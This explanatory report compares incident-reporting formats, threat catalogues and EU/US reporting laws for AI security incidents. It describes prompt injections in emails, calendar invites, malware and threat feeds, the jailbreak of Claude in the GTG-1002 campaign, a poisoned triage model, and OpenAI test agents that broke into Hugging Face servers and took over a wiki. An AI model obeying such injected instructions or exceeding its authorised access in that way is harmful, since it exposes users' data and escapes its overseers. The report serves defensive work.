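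The common record has 30 fields, eight of them required: the format version, a title, a description, how the AI system was related to the incident, who is submitting the report, a link to supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. For AIXBT, a reporter would enter "incident" as the severity and "economic/property" as the type of harm, whichever explanation was true.

Apart from the free-text description, the two versions of the AIXBT theft could produce almost the same record. The field for how the AI system was related to the incident might differ. "Direct cause" would be a natural answer if the attacker tricked the agent, and "contributing factor" might be better if the attacker broke into the dashboard. The standard answers don't include an attack on the system, although reporters can write their own. The optional fields include one for a link between the incident and the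 model, but none for the attacker's access or the defences that failed.

This is a good argument for the security part, but it doesn't show that the common part is flawed. A regulator who wants to know how much money people lose through AI agents needs to know the amount lost and the victim, but not what access the attacker had.

The common record handles near misses better than the taxonomy does. Its severity field includes "hazard" and "serious hazard", for events that could plausibly have led to harm. The insurer could therefore report the doctored photographs as a hazard, even though nobody used the corrupted model.

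The machine-readable version of the format in Part 2 has errors, such as missing commas, that would stop ordinary software from loading it. ETSI's earlier plan, which Cadzow describes in *Polish presidency AI workshop*, also included a common scoring system for incidents. The published common record has only severity labels, and Bieringer and colleagues list CVSS-like scores as one possible next step.

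### The missing security part

ETSI published Parts 1 and 2 in March 2026. Part 3 does not appear to be out yet. The published parts give its title, "Security Container", but do not describe its fields. Bieringer and colleagues, whose paper includes figures from July 2026, state that ETSI has adopted their taxonomy as the basis for its standard, but they also write "if our taxonomy gains acceptance as an ETSI standard". The most likely explanation is that ETSI has chosen the taxonomy as a starting point and has not finished the standard.

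A company using AICIE can currently report that an attack happened and what it cost, but the format has no dedicated fields for how the attack worked. The company can put those details in the description or attach another document. This may be enough for a person reading one report, but software can't easily search thousands of such reports for the same weakness.

The standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing their own version of the OECD framework. In *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, Garris describes a working draft with 36 data elements that should remain compatible with the OECD's 29. The draft defines an AI incident as an event that results *or can result* in harm, and expressly includes near misses. ISO's page still lists the standard as under development, with a project target date of October 2027.

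Garris, who edits the draft, presents it as a complement to other reporting systems, and his team has compared it with CVE and ATLAS. In principle, a company could use the ISO record for the AI system and the harm, and a security record for the attack. This would avoid having to choose between a separate reporting system and an overloaded general form, as long as the definitions are compatible.

If ETSI copies the taxonomy's definition into Part 3, the insurer could file the doctored photographs as a hazard in the common record but could not add a security record, because nobody suffered harm. Part 3 would then lack the details it was designed to hold about the attack and the check that caught it. ETSI could prevent this by letting reporters attach Part 3 to any incident or hazard in which they suspect an attacker. It could also let them record conventional weaknesses there, so that a company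 in the position of AIXBT's maintainer could report a breached dashboard without first deciding whether the theft counts as AI security.

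## Categories used in threat intelligence

AICIE has no dedicated fields for how an attack worked, but threat-intelligence analysts can already describe this with the numbered techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues. If an analyst writes "T1078" in a report on a break-in, a reader at another company can look up the number, learn that the intruder used a valid account, and find advice on detecting this technique.

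### How ATLAS and ATT&CK divide the field

The ATLAS and ATT&CK catalogues both group techniques under tactics. A tactic is the attacker's goal at some stage, such as getting in or stealing passwords, and a technique is one way of achieving it. A technique for deceiving a model belongs in ATLAS, while one for moving between servers belongs in ATT&CK.

In the ATLAS data that MITRE (2026) released in July, 14 of the 16 tactics link to a tactic in ATT&CK and describe the same stage of an attack applied to AI. In reconnaissance, for example, the attacker finds out which models the victim uses. The other two tactics have no counterpart in ATT&CK. AI Model Access covers everything from questioning a public chatbot to knowing a model's internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as poisoning a model or training a substitute to practise on.

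Many attacks need both catalogues. Suppose the insurer has an assistant that reads incoming email and can reply to it. An attacker uses it to get a password for a file server that runs no AI:

| Step | ATLAS | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker sends an email containing instructions for the assistant | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | Phishing (T1566) is closest, though no person has to be fooled |
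| The assistant follows them and replies with a password from an employee's mailbox | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) |
| The attacker logs in to the file server | None needed | Valid Accounts (T1078) |
| The attacker connects to other machines | None needed | Remote Services (T1021) |
| The attacker packs up files to steal | None needed | Archive Collected Data (T1560) |

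MITRE's definition of AML.T0093, *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application*, includes shared documents and service-desk tickets as well as email, so the insurer should check those too. If the attacker had moved on to the servers where the insurer keeps its models, ATLAS's Lateral Movement tactic would also have applied.

A report should list the techniques from both catalogues because the insurer must remove the intruder and restrict the assistant, which could otherwise give the new password to the next person who asks.

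This division was clearer until October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month announces version 20 of ATT&CK, with new "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study aid that reproduces the new version, marks direct and indirect prompt injection as new entries. An analyst can now describe nearly all of the attack on the insurer using ATT&CK alone.

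This change supports the case for handling AI flaws inside existing systems. So does an estimate in Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* that about 70 percent of ATLAS's recommended defences correspond to existing security controls. However, Vectra AI is a vendor, and the remaining 30 percent could include the defences that conventional teams most lack. The change also makes counting harder, because indirect prompt injection now has a number in each catalogue, and anyone who combines reports from both will have to treat the two numbers as one technique.

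### How ATLAS has grown

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques (more specific versions of a technique) and 33 case studies in ATLAS as of September 2025. Vectra AI counted 84, 56 and 42 as of November. An undated page from the training organisation EC-Council gives 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 defences. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, since the two together already came to 140 in November. The count of 31 case studies in Bieringer and colleagues' comparison of databases is out of date.

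ATLAS includes techniques that have worked only in research, so a longer catalogue doesn't mean that attacks have become more common. Since September 2025, each entry has had a maturity label. From lowest to highest, the labels are "feasible", for techniques shown to work in a research setting, "demonstrated" and "realized". Companies can use them to decide which techniques to defend against first.

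Many of the additions concern AI agents. MITRE developed the first group with the security company Zenity in 2025, and added Lateral Movement that October. According to its description, agents are valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary users. The following February, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS and looked for techniques that attackers depend on, since blocking one could stop several kinds of attack.

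Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project whose latest phase ended in April 2026 added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS. MITRE now releases ATLAS updates monthly, while the last two major versions of ATT&CK came out almost six months apart. MITRE has also begun writing rapid reports on major AI security events.

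MITRE has also run an AI incident-sharing initiative since October 2024. Organisations submit accounts of attacks, and participants receive versions that do not identify the victim. The initiative could collect cases that companies would never publish, though outsiders will not see them until MITRE turns them into techniques or case studies.

### Schemes that sort by goal or by the role of AI

NIST's AI 100-2 covers only attacks on models, which it sorts by the attacker's goals, capabilities, and knowledge of the system. A Cisco post by two co-authors of the 2025 edition describes the goals. Three are close to violations of the usual security properties: making a model unavailable, making its answers wrong, and extracting private information about the model or its training data. The fourth, misuse, applies to generative models, which produce text or images, and involves getting the model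 to produce something harmful to others.

The jailbreak in the GTG-1002 campaign fits the misuse category in AI 100-2 well, but the later break-in at a bank does not, because AI 100-2 does not cover stolen logins. ShadowRay's open dashboard has no obvious place in the taxonomy either. The taxonomy is most useful once an investigator knows that somebody attacked a model. The 2025 edition added an index of attacks, so incident reports can cite a specific entry.

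NIST's Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is broader. It has three headings: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. Hugging Face's use of a language model to read its logs belongs under the second heading, and the GTG-1002 intrusions belong under the third. EchoLeak and ShadowRay would probably both come under the first, although only EchoLeak involved a deceived model. The profile is meant to help organisations plan their defences, which does not require separating these two kinds of incident.

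Schröer, Pajola and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting AI for Attacks*, distinguish "adversarial AI" (exploiting weaknesses specific to a model) from "offensive AI" (deliberately using AI to harm another party). They found that academic papers and news articles confuse the two, partly because the words sound alike. Some writers also assume that adversarial AI is always malicious, but an engineer can use the same techniques to make a model more robust.

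One attack can be both adversarial AI and offensive AI. In one example, researchers queried a malware detector made by the security company Kaspersky, trained a substitute model on its answers, and used the substitute to design malware the detector would miss. AI was both the target and a tool. In the GTG-1002 campaign, jailbreaking Claude was adversarial AI, and the attackers' subsequent use of Claude against other organisations was offensive AI.

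The Hugging Face intrusion does not fit clearly under either "offensive AI" or "adversarial AI", because the agents exploited ordinary server flaws and no person is known to have directed them. Schröer and colleagues exclude harm caused by negligence or misconfiguration from offensive AI. They say an adversary need not be a physical person, but they say this about adversarial AI, not offensive AI.

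### Which techniques marked the high-risk accounts

Anthropic has used ATT&CK to study what attackers ask its models to do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the techniques to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

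They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. A traditional formula for cyber risk multiplies its components:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

If a formula multiplies the components of risk, the result is zero whenever any component is zero. Suppose someone gets Claude to write working malware, but Anthropic knows of no victim. The impact is zero, so the formula gives a risk of zero, even though Anthropic would want to look at the account. Guru and colleagues therefore add three components instead: the threat posed by the account's user, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The score indicates how much concern a case deserves, not whether an attack will succeed.

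Of the accounts, 560 (67 percent) used Claude to write malware, while only 54 (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as strong a marker of high risk. The highest-risk accounts were also three to five times as likely as accounts overall to use Claude for tasks such as extracting stored passwords or connecting to other machines remotely.

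The user's technical skill and the number of techniques were much more weakly correlated with risk, each at less than 0.3. A user who asked for help with 30 techniques was not necessarily more dangerous than one who asked for help with ten.

The result for lateral movement may partly reflect how the score is calculated, because someone working inside a live network is likely to get a higher impact mark than someone still writing a program. Guru and colleagues checked for a similar problem with technical skill and found that leaving it out of the score hardly changed the ranking. They do not report the same check for impact.

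The figures also cover only what people asked Claude to do. An attacker who used Claude to write malware may have moved through the victim's network without AI, so the share of these attackers who moved between machines may be higher than 6.5 percent. Anthropic chose accounts it had enough detail about, so they are not a random sample. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

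The distinction between preparing an attack and carrying it out is still useful to a developer. Someone who asks for a phishing email may never send it, but a request to extract passwords from a running server suggests there is already a victim to warn, unless the user is a legitimate security tester.

### What a network catalogue leaves out

The GTG-1002 group received the maximum score of 100. It stood out because Claude chained the steps together and decided what to do next. Its list of techniques was not unusual. The group used 30 techniques, while the median account used 16 and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

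An ATT&CK technique number shows that an intruder extracted passwords, but not whether a person or a model chose to do it. Two intrusions could have identical lists of techniques even if a person typed every command over a week in one and an agent finished the other in an hour, leaving the victim much less time to respond. The lists also omit which model the attacker used and how the attacker got past its safeguards, which the model's developer needs to know.

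Guru and colleagues want ATT&CK to add categories for autonomous behaviour that apply across techniques, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE. El lado del mal's *Anthropic LLM ATT&CK Navigator* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, objects that ATLAS already exists and is the catalogue to develop. But ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI systems, and a victim of GTG-1002 might not have had any AI systems. Recording the campaign's automation only in ATLAS would again mix attacks that use AI with attacks on AI.

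A simpler solution would be a field, usable with either catalogue, recording whether a person or a model chose the steps. MITRE's summary of ATT&CK version 20 mentions a new entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, but not the broader categories that Anthropic wants.

### Indicators for an attack made of words

Technique numbers help defenders understand an attack, but defenders also need indicators they can search for in their logs. In an attack like EchoLeak, the text of the malicious email is an obvious but poor indicator, because the attacker can reword or translate it in seconds, and changing a single letter gives it a different hash.

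The Pyramid of Pain ranks indicators by how much trouble blocking them causes attackers. It places hashes of malware files and server addresses low because attackers can easily replace them. The wording of a prompt is even easier to replace, since the attacker doesn't need a new program or server.

The prompt may also be deleted before anyone investigates. Proofpoint describes a criminal tool that creates calendar invitations with a prompt written into the meeting agenda. An AI assistant that summarises the invitation reads the prompt too. One such prompt contained instructions to upload financial data to a location the attacker controlled and then delete the prompt itself.

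*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) suggests also searching for the channel that delivered the prompt and the pattern of the web address that receives the stolen data. In Proofpoint's example, a defender could look for calendar invitations from strangers and block the upload address. The attacker can change that address too, but doing so takes more than rewriting a sentence. The insurer could also watch for a sequence of actions, such as its assistant reading an outside email, opening an internal file and then contacting an unfamiliar server. An attacker would find this sequence harder to avoid, because the theft depends on it. Beckwith (2026), in *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, argues more generally that defenders facing AI cyberattacks should look at behaviour as well as traditional indicators.

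The paper also recommends recording the parts of an attack separately. Its example is a malware sample, analysed by the security company Check Point, that contained an instruction for any AI tool examining it to reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED". The instruction failed against the models Check Point tried. A search for those words would find copies of this failed attack. Other companies would have more reason to test their own tools, before somebody writes a better version, if the record stated that the malware file carried the instruction and that the instruction was meant to make an AI tool mark the file as harmless.

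Another approach is to look for similar text instead of identical text. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by four researchers at Orange Innovation Poland, proposes indicators for each phase of an AI system's supply chain and discusses ways to measure how closely a new item resembles a known one. For text, a common method uses a model to turn each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. If *a* and *b* are two such lists, their similarity is

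(a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A result of 1 means that the lists point in exactly the same direction, and a result near 0 means they have little in common. The defender has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. Raising the threshold flags fewer legitimate messages but misses more reworded attacks. EchoLeak's email would be especially difficult to detect because its author worded it as ordinary business correspondence.

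Organisations often exchange indicators in STIX, a format that security software can read, and send them through its companion protocol, TAXII. MITRE already publishes ATLAS in STIX, so analysts can import its technique numbers. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) proposes adding fields for poisoning attempts and patterns of prompt injection. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* proposes that companies share structured records through STIX instead of collections of raw prompts. Both ideas are still proposals, but using STIX would spare companies a separate exchange for AI attacks.

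Raw prompts also need to be handled with caution because they can manipulate AI tools that read them. According to *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026), an attacker could submit a malicious address to a public threat feed and hide a prompt injection in its description. If a company's security team used an AI tool to read the feed, the tool might follow the injected instruction. The paper assumes the attacker can write whatever a successful injection requires, so it does not show how often this would work. Still, a tool that can close security alerts or change firewall rules should not read strangers' descriptions without supervision. The same applies to the disclosure datasets that Bieringer and colleagues propose, since they would contain only inputs known to cause harm.

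### Which scheme answers which question

No single scheme is enough to answer all four questions about an incident. "Partly" means an analyst can often infer the answer but still has to confirm it.

| Scheme | What did it hit? | Which weakness? | What did the attacker use? | Did anyone intend harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Partly: the kind of AI system | Partly: the technique often reveals it | Partly: techniques, but seldom who chose them | Assumes an adversary |
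| ATT&CK | Partly: the kind of computer or service | Partly: the technique often reveals it | Partly: tools, and some uses of AI | Assumes an adversary |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Yes, if it was a model | Partly: the type of attack on the model | No | Assumes an attacker and records the goal |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (2025 draft) | Partly: whether an AI system needs securing | No | Partly: whether the attack was AI-enabled | No |
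| Adversarial and offensive AI | Partly: whether a model was the target | Partly: whether it was specific to AI | Yes, as far as AI is concerned | Required for offensive AI only |
| Anthropic's risk score with ATT&CK | Partly: actual or potential impact | Partly: through ATT&CK | Yes, for the use of Claude | Partly: as part of the user's threat profile |

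## Who must be told, and how soon

Using ATT&CK or ATLAS is voluntary, but many organisations have a legal duty to report incidents, sometimes within 24 hours. Which law applies depends mainly on who is reporting and what the incident did. The weakness the attacker exploited determines the repair, but it may not affect which law applies. If the insurer's customer records turn up for sale, the insurer has 72 hours under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to tell the data-protection authority, whether the thief got them by prompting an AI system or by using a password.

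The next table compares six other sets of rules as they stood in late 2026.

| Rules | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadlines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Larger organisations in listed sectors, including health | Significant compromise of data or services | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | In force through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of connected devices and software | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | In force since 11 September 2026 |
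| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious harm | 2 to 15 days | No practical effect before December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (EU) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious harm; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | In force since August 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the largest models | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
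| CIRCIA (US) | Critical infrastructure organisations | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | No final rule published by 11 November 2026 |

### Harm and compromise

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that run on computer networks. An organisation has to report any significant incident, even if there was no attacker. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others.

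The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) places the reporting duty on a product's maker instead of the organisation using it. According to Mondaq's *Connected Devices And Software* (2026), makers must report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. EchoLeak would not have counted as an actively exploited vulnerability, because only researchers appear to have exploited it.

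Under these rules, the argument over whether Ray's missing authentication was a flaw or a feature could have legal consequences. Suppose the CRA covered Ray and strangers were again running programs through open dashboards. If Anyscale still held that the missing authentication was not a vulnerability, it could argue that it had no exploited vulnerability to report.

The AI Act has a different test. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

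- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An intruder who copies an electricity supplier's demand-forecasting model may cause a significant incident under NIS2 without causing any of the harm that would make it a serious incident under the AI Act. A diagnostic model that misses tumours because its developer chose poor training data may cause a serious incident under the AI Act even though nobody compromised a network.

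### When Article 73 starts to apply

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to report serious incidents. The reports go to national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale (Latham & Watkins, 2025). Jones Walker (2025) gives deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the incident's type and severity. A provider has ten days to report a death.

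Providers expected this duty to begin on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted an amending law, the AI Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). It postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. Pinsent Masons, writing when lawmakers reached their provisional agreement, counted incident reporting among the delayed rules. The two readings have the same practical result for now, because the rules for deciding whether a system is high-risk are among those postponed, so no provider can yet have a system that Article 73 clearly covers.

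Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The official guidance is late too. The Commission published a draft in September 2025, with a reporting template and an explanation of how Article 73 overlaps with other reporting laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), written after the Omnibus became law, says the final version had not yet appeared.

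Some reports will eventually go to a different recipient. The Omnibus makes the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, solely responsible for most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the Office's wider powers will include receiving serious incident reports.

### What OpenAI reported to the AI Office

Article 55 requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the Omnibus did not delay this duty. The voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines for companies that sign it: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Theft of model weights is a cybersecurity breach under the Code, so a signatory may have to report a theft that has not yet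 hurt anyone.

OpenAI, which signed the Code, told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the intrusion reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

Article 2 of the AI Act may leave a gap, because it excludes testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. If all of them had run on the research model, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the attack. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the US has a similar exception for structured testing.

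OpenAI also reported that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that this met the legal definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received the report, but did not say when or under which article.

Hennis, who writes for a company that sells AI compliance training, points out that a developer might classify a doubtful case as minor to avoid looking guilty. The Code tries to prevent this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also has developers consider near misses, which the AI Act does not mention, when they reassess their safety measures.

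### California and the federal rule

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
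4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The developer reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. If a thief used a stolen password to copy a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the theft to California, but would have five days to report it under the EU's Code.

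The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody either, so only the fourth category, deception, might fit. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion might not apply. Someone would still have to show that the agents' behaviour increased the risk of catastrophe.

CIRCIA, a 2022 federal law, covers attacks on critical infrastructure and has no special category for AI. CISA must write detailed rules before anyone has to report. It sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Until CISA publishes the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the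 rule mentions AI.

The reporting trigger that National Law Review describes does not depend on whether AI was involved. An incident counts if it is substantial and actually jeopardises information or an information system "without lawful authority". OpenAI's agents had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's servers, so the lack of a human attacker would probably not matter. An accidental malfunction might not count, though it can under NIS2.

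The final rule may differ from the 2024 draft. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) records complaints that the draft would flood the agency with minor reports, demand sensitive information from victims and do little to align CIRCIA with other reporting rules. Some of those other rules already apply. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, cleared defence contractors have 72 hours to report, and publicly traded companies have four days to file a disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

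In the meantime, organisations can report to CISA voluntarily. CISA's form, updated on 9 November, covers malware, social engineering, hacking and insiders, and uses ATT&CK to describe what the attacker did. ATT&CK now includes prompt injection, so a company could at least name that technique, even though the form was designed for ordinary intrusions.

### A hospital whose triage system goes wrong

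Suppose a large hospital in the EU uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first. The supplier sells it as a medical device and regularly retrains it on the hospital's past cases. One Monday, staff notice that the system is giving urgent cases a low priority and that a patient has died after waiting too long. They switch the system off and call the supplier.

On Wednesday the hospital finds that someone used a stolen password to alter patient records. Its engineers assume the AI system was reading the altered records. The following Monday, the supplier finds that the latest version of the model was also trained on them.

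| Date | How the hospital and supplier classify the event | Reports and deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 December 2026, 09:00 | Malfunction | Supplier to the medical-device authority, by 17 December |
| Wednesday 9 December, 14:00 | Intrusion | Hospital to the national cybersecurity authority or response team: early warning by 14:00 on 10 December, fuller notification by 14:00 on 12 December, final report within a month of that notification |
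| Wednesday 9 December, 14:00 | Intrusion | Hospital to the data-protection authority, by 14:00 on 12 December |
| Monday 14 December, 10:00 | Poisoning | Supplier adds the cause to its device report and warns other hospitals using that version; hospital adds it to its final cybersecurity report |

The device deadline comes from the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which gives manufacturers up to ten days to report a death after they learn of it. The GDPR applies because unlawfully altering personal data is a breach, even if nobody copies the data.

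Discovering the poisoning does not set a new reporting deadline in this case. If the system were ordinary software, the supplier would probably have to send an early warning by 10:00 on 15 December under the CRA, which excludes medical devices. If the system used a general-purpose model from a company that had signed the Code, that company would also have to report the death within ten days of learning that its model was involved.

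The hospital may have missed a deadline by Wednesday. A fault that corrupts triage and forces the hospital to shut the system down could be a significant incident under NIS2, even without an attacker. If so, the early warning was due at 09:00 on Tuesday. Waiting for proof of an intrusion before calling the cybersecurity authority would be a mistake.

The hospital should also keep each earlier classification when it adds a new one. If it had kept treating the event as a malfunction, the intruder could still be logged in and other hospitals would have no warning about the stolen password. Treating it only as an intrusion might have led the hospital to restore the records from a backup and switch the system back on with a model that still gave the wrong priorities. All three descriptions are partly true, and the reports go to authorities that can act on different parts of the problem.

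The AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, but if the system is also a medical device, its provider will have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. Deaths and injuries will still go through the medical-device rules. From December 2027 at the earliest, the provider of triage software that is not a medical device would have ten days to report the death. Article 73 also bars a provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that might hide the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. A provider that immediately retrained the model and deleted the old version could therefore break the rule, even if it was trying to help.

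In the US, the hospital would have no duty under CIRCIA until the final rule takes effect. The 2024 draft covers hospitals of any size, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). Under that draft, the 72 hours would probably start on Wednesday, when the hospital had reason to believe somebody had broken in.

### Plans for a single reporting point

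The CRA already requires makers to report through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point at ENISA for reports under several other laws, including NIS2 and the GDPR. The AI Omnibus came from a separate proposal and amended only the AI Act and the rules on aviation and machinery.

The US approach is more modest. Under the draft CIRCIA rule, an organisation that has reported to another federal agency may not have to report to CISA as well if the two agencies have an information-sharing agreement.

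The Commission's proposal would let the triage hospital send its cybersecurity and data-protection reports through one website. The hospital would still have to work out which duties applied and when each deadline began. The proposal did not cover the supplier's medical-device report or reports under Article 73. The authorities that knew about the stolen password might therefore not hear about the poisoned model unless the hospital or supplier told them.
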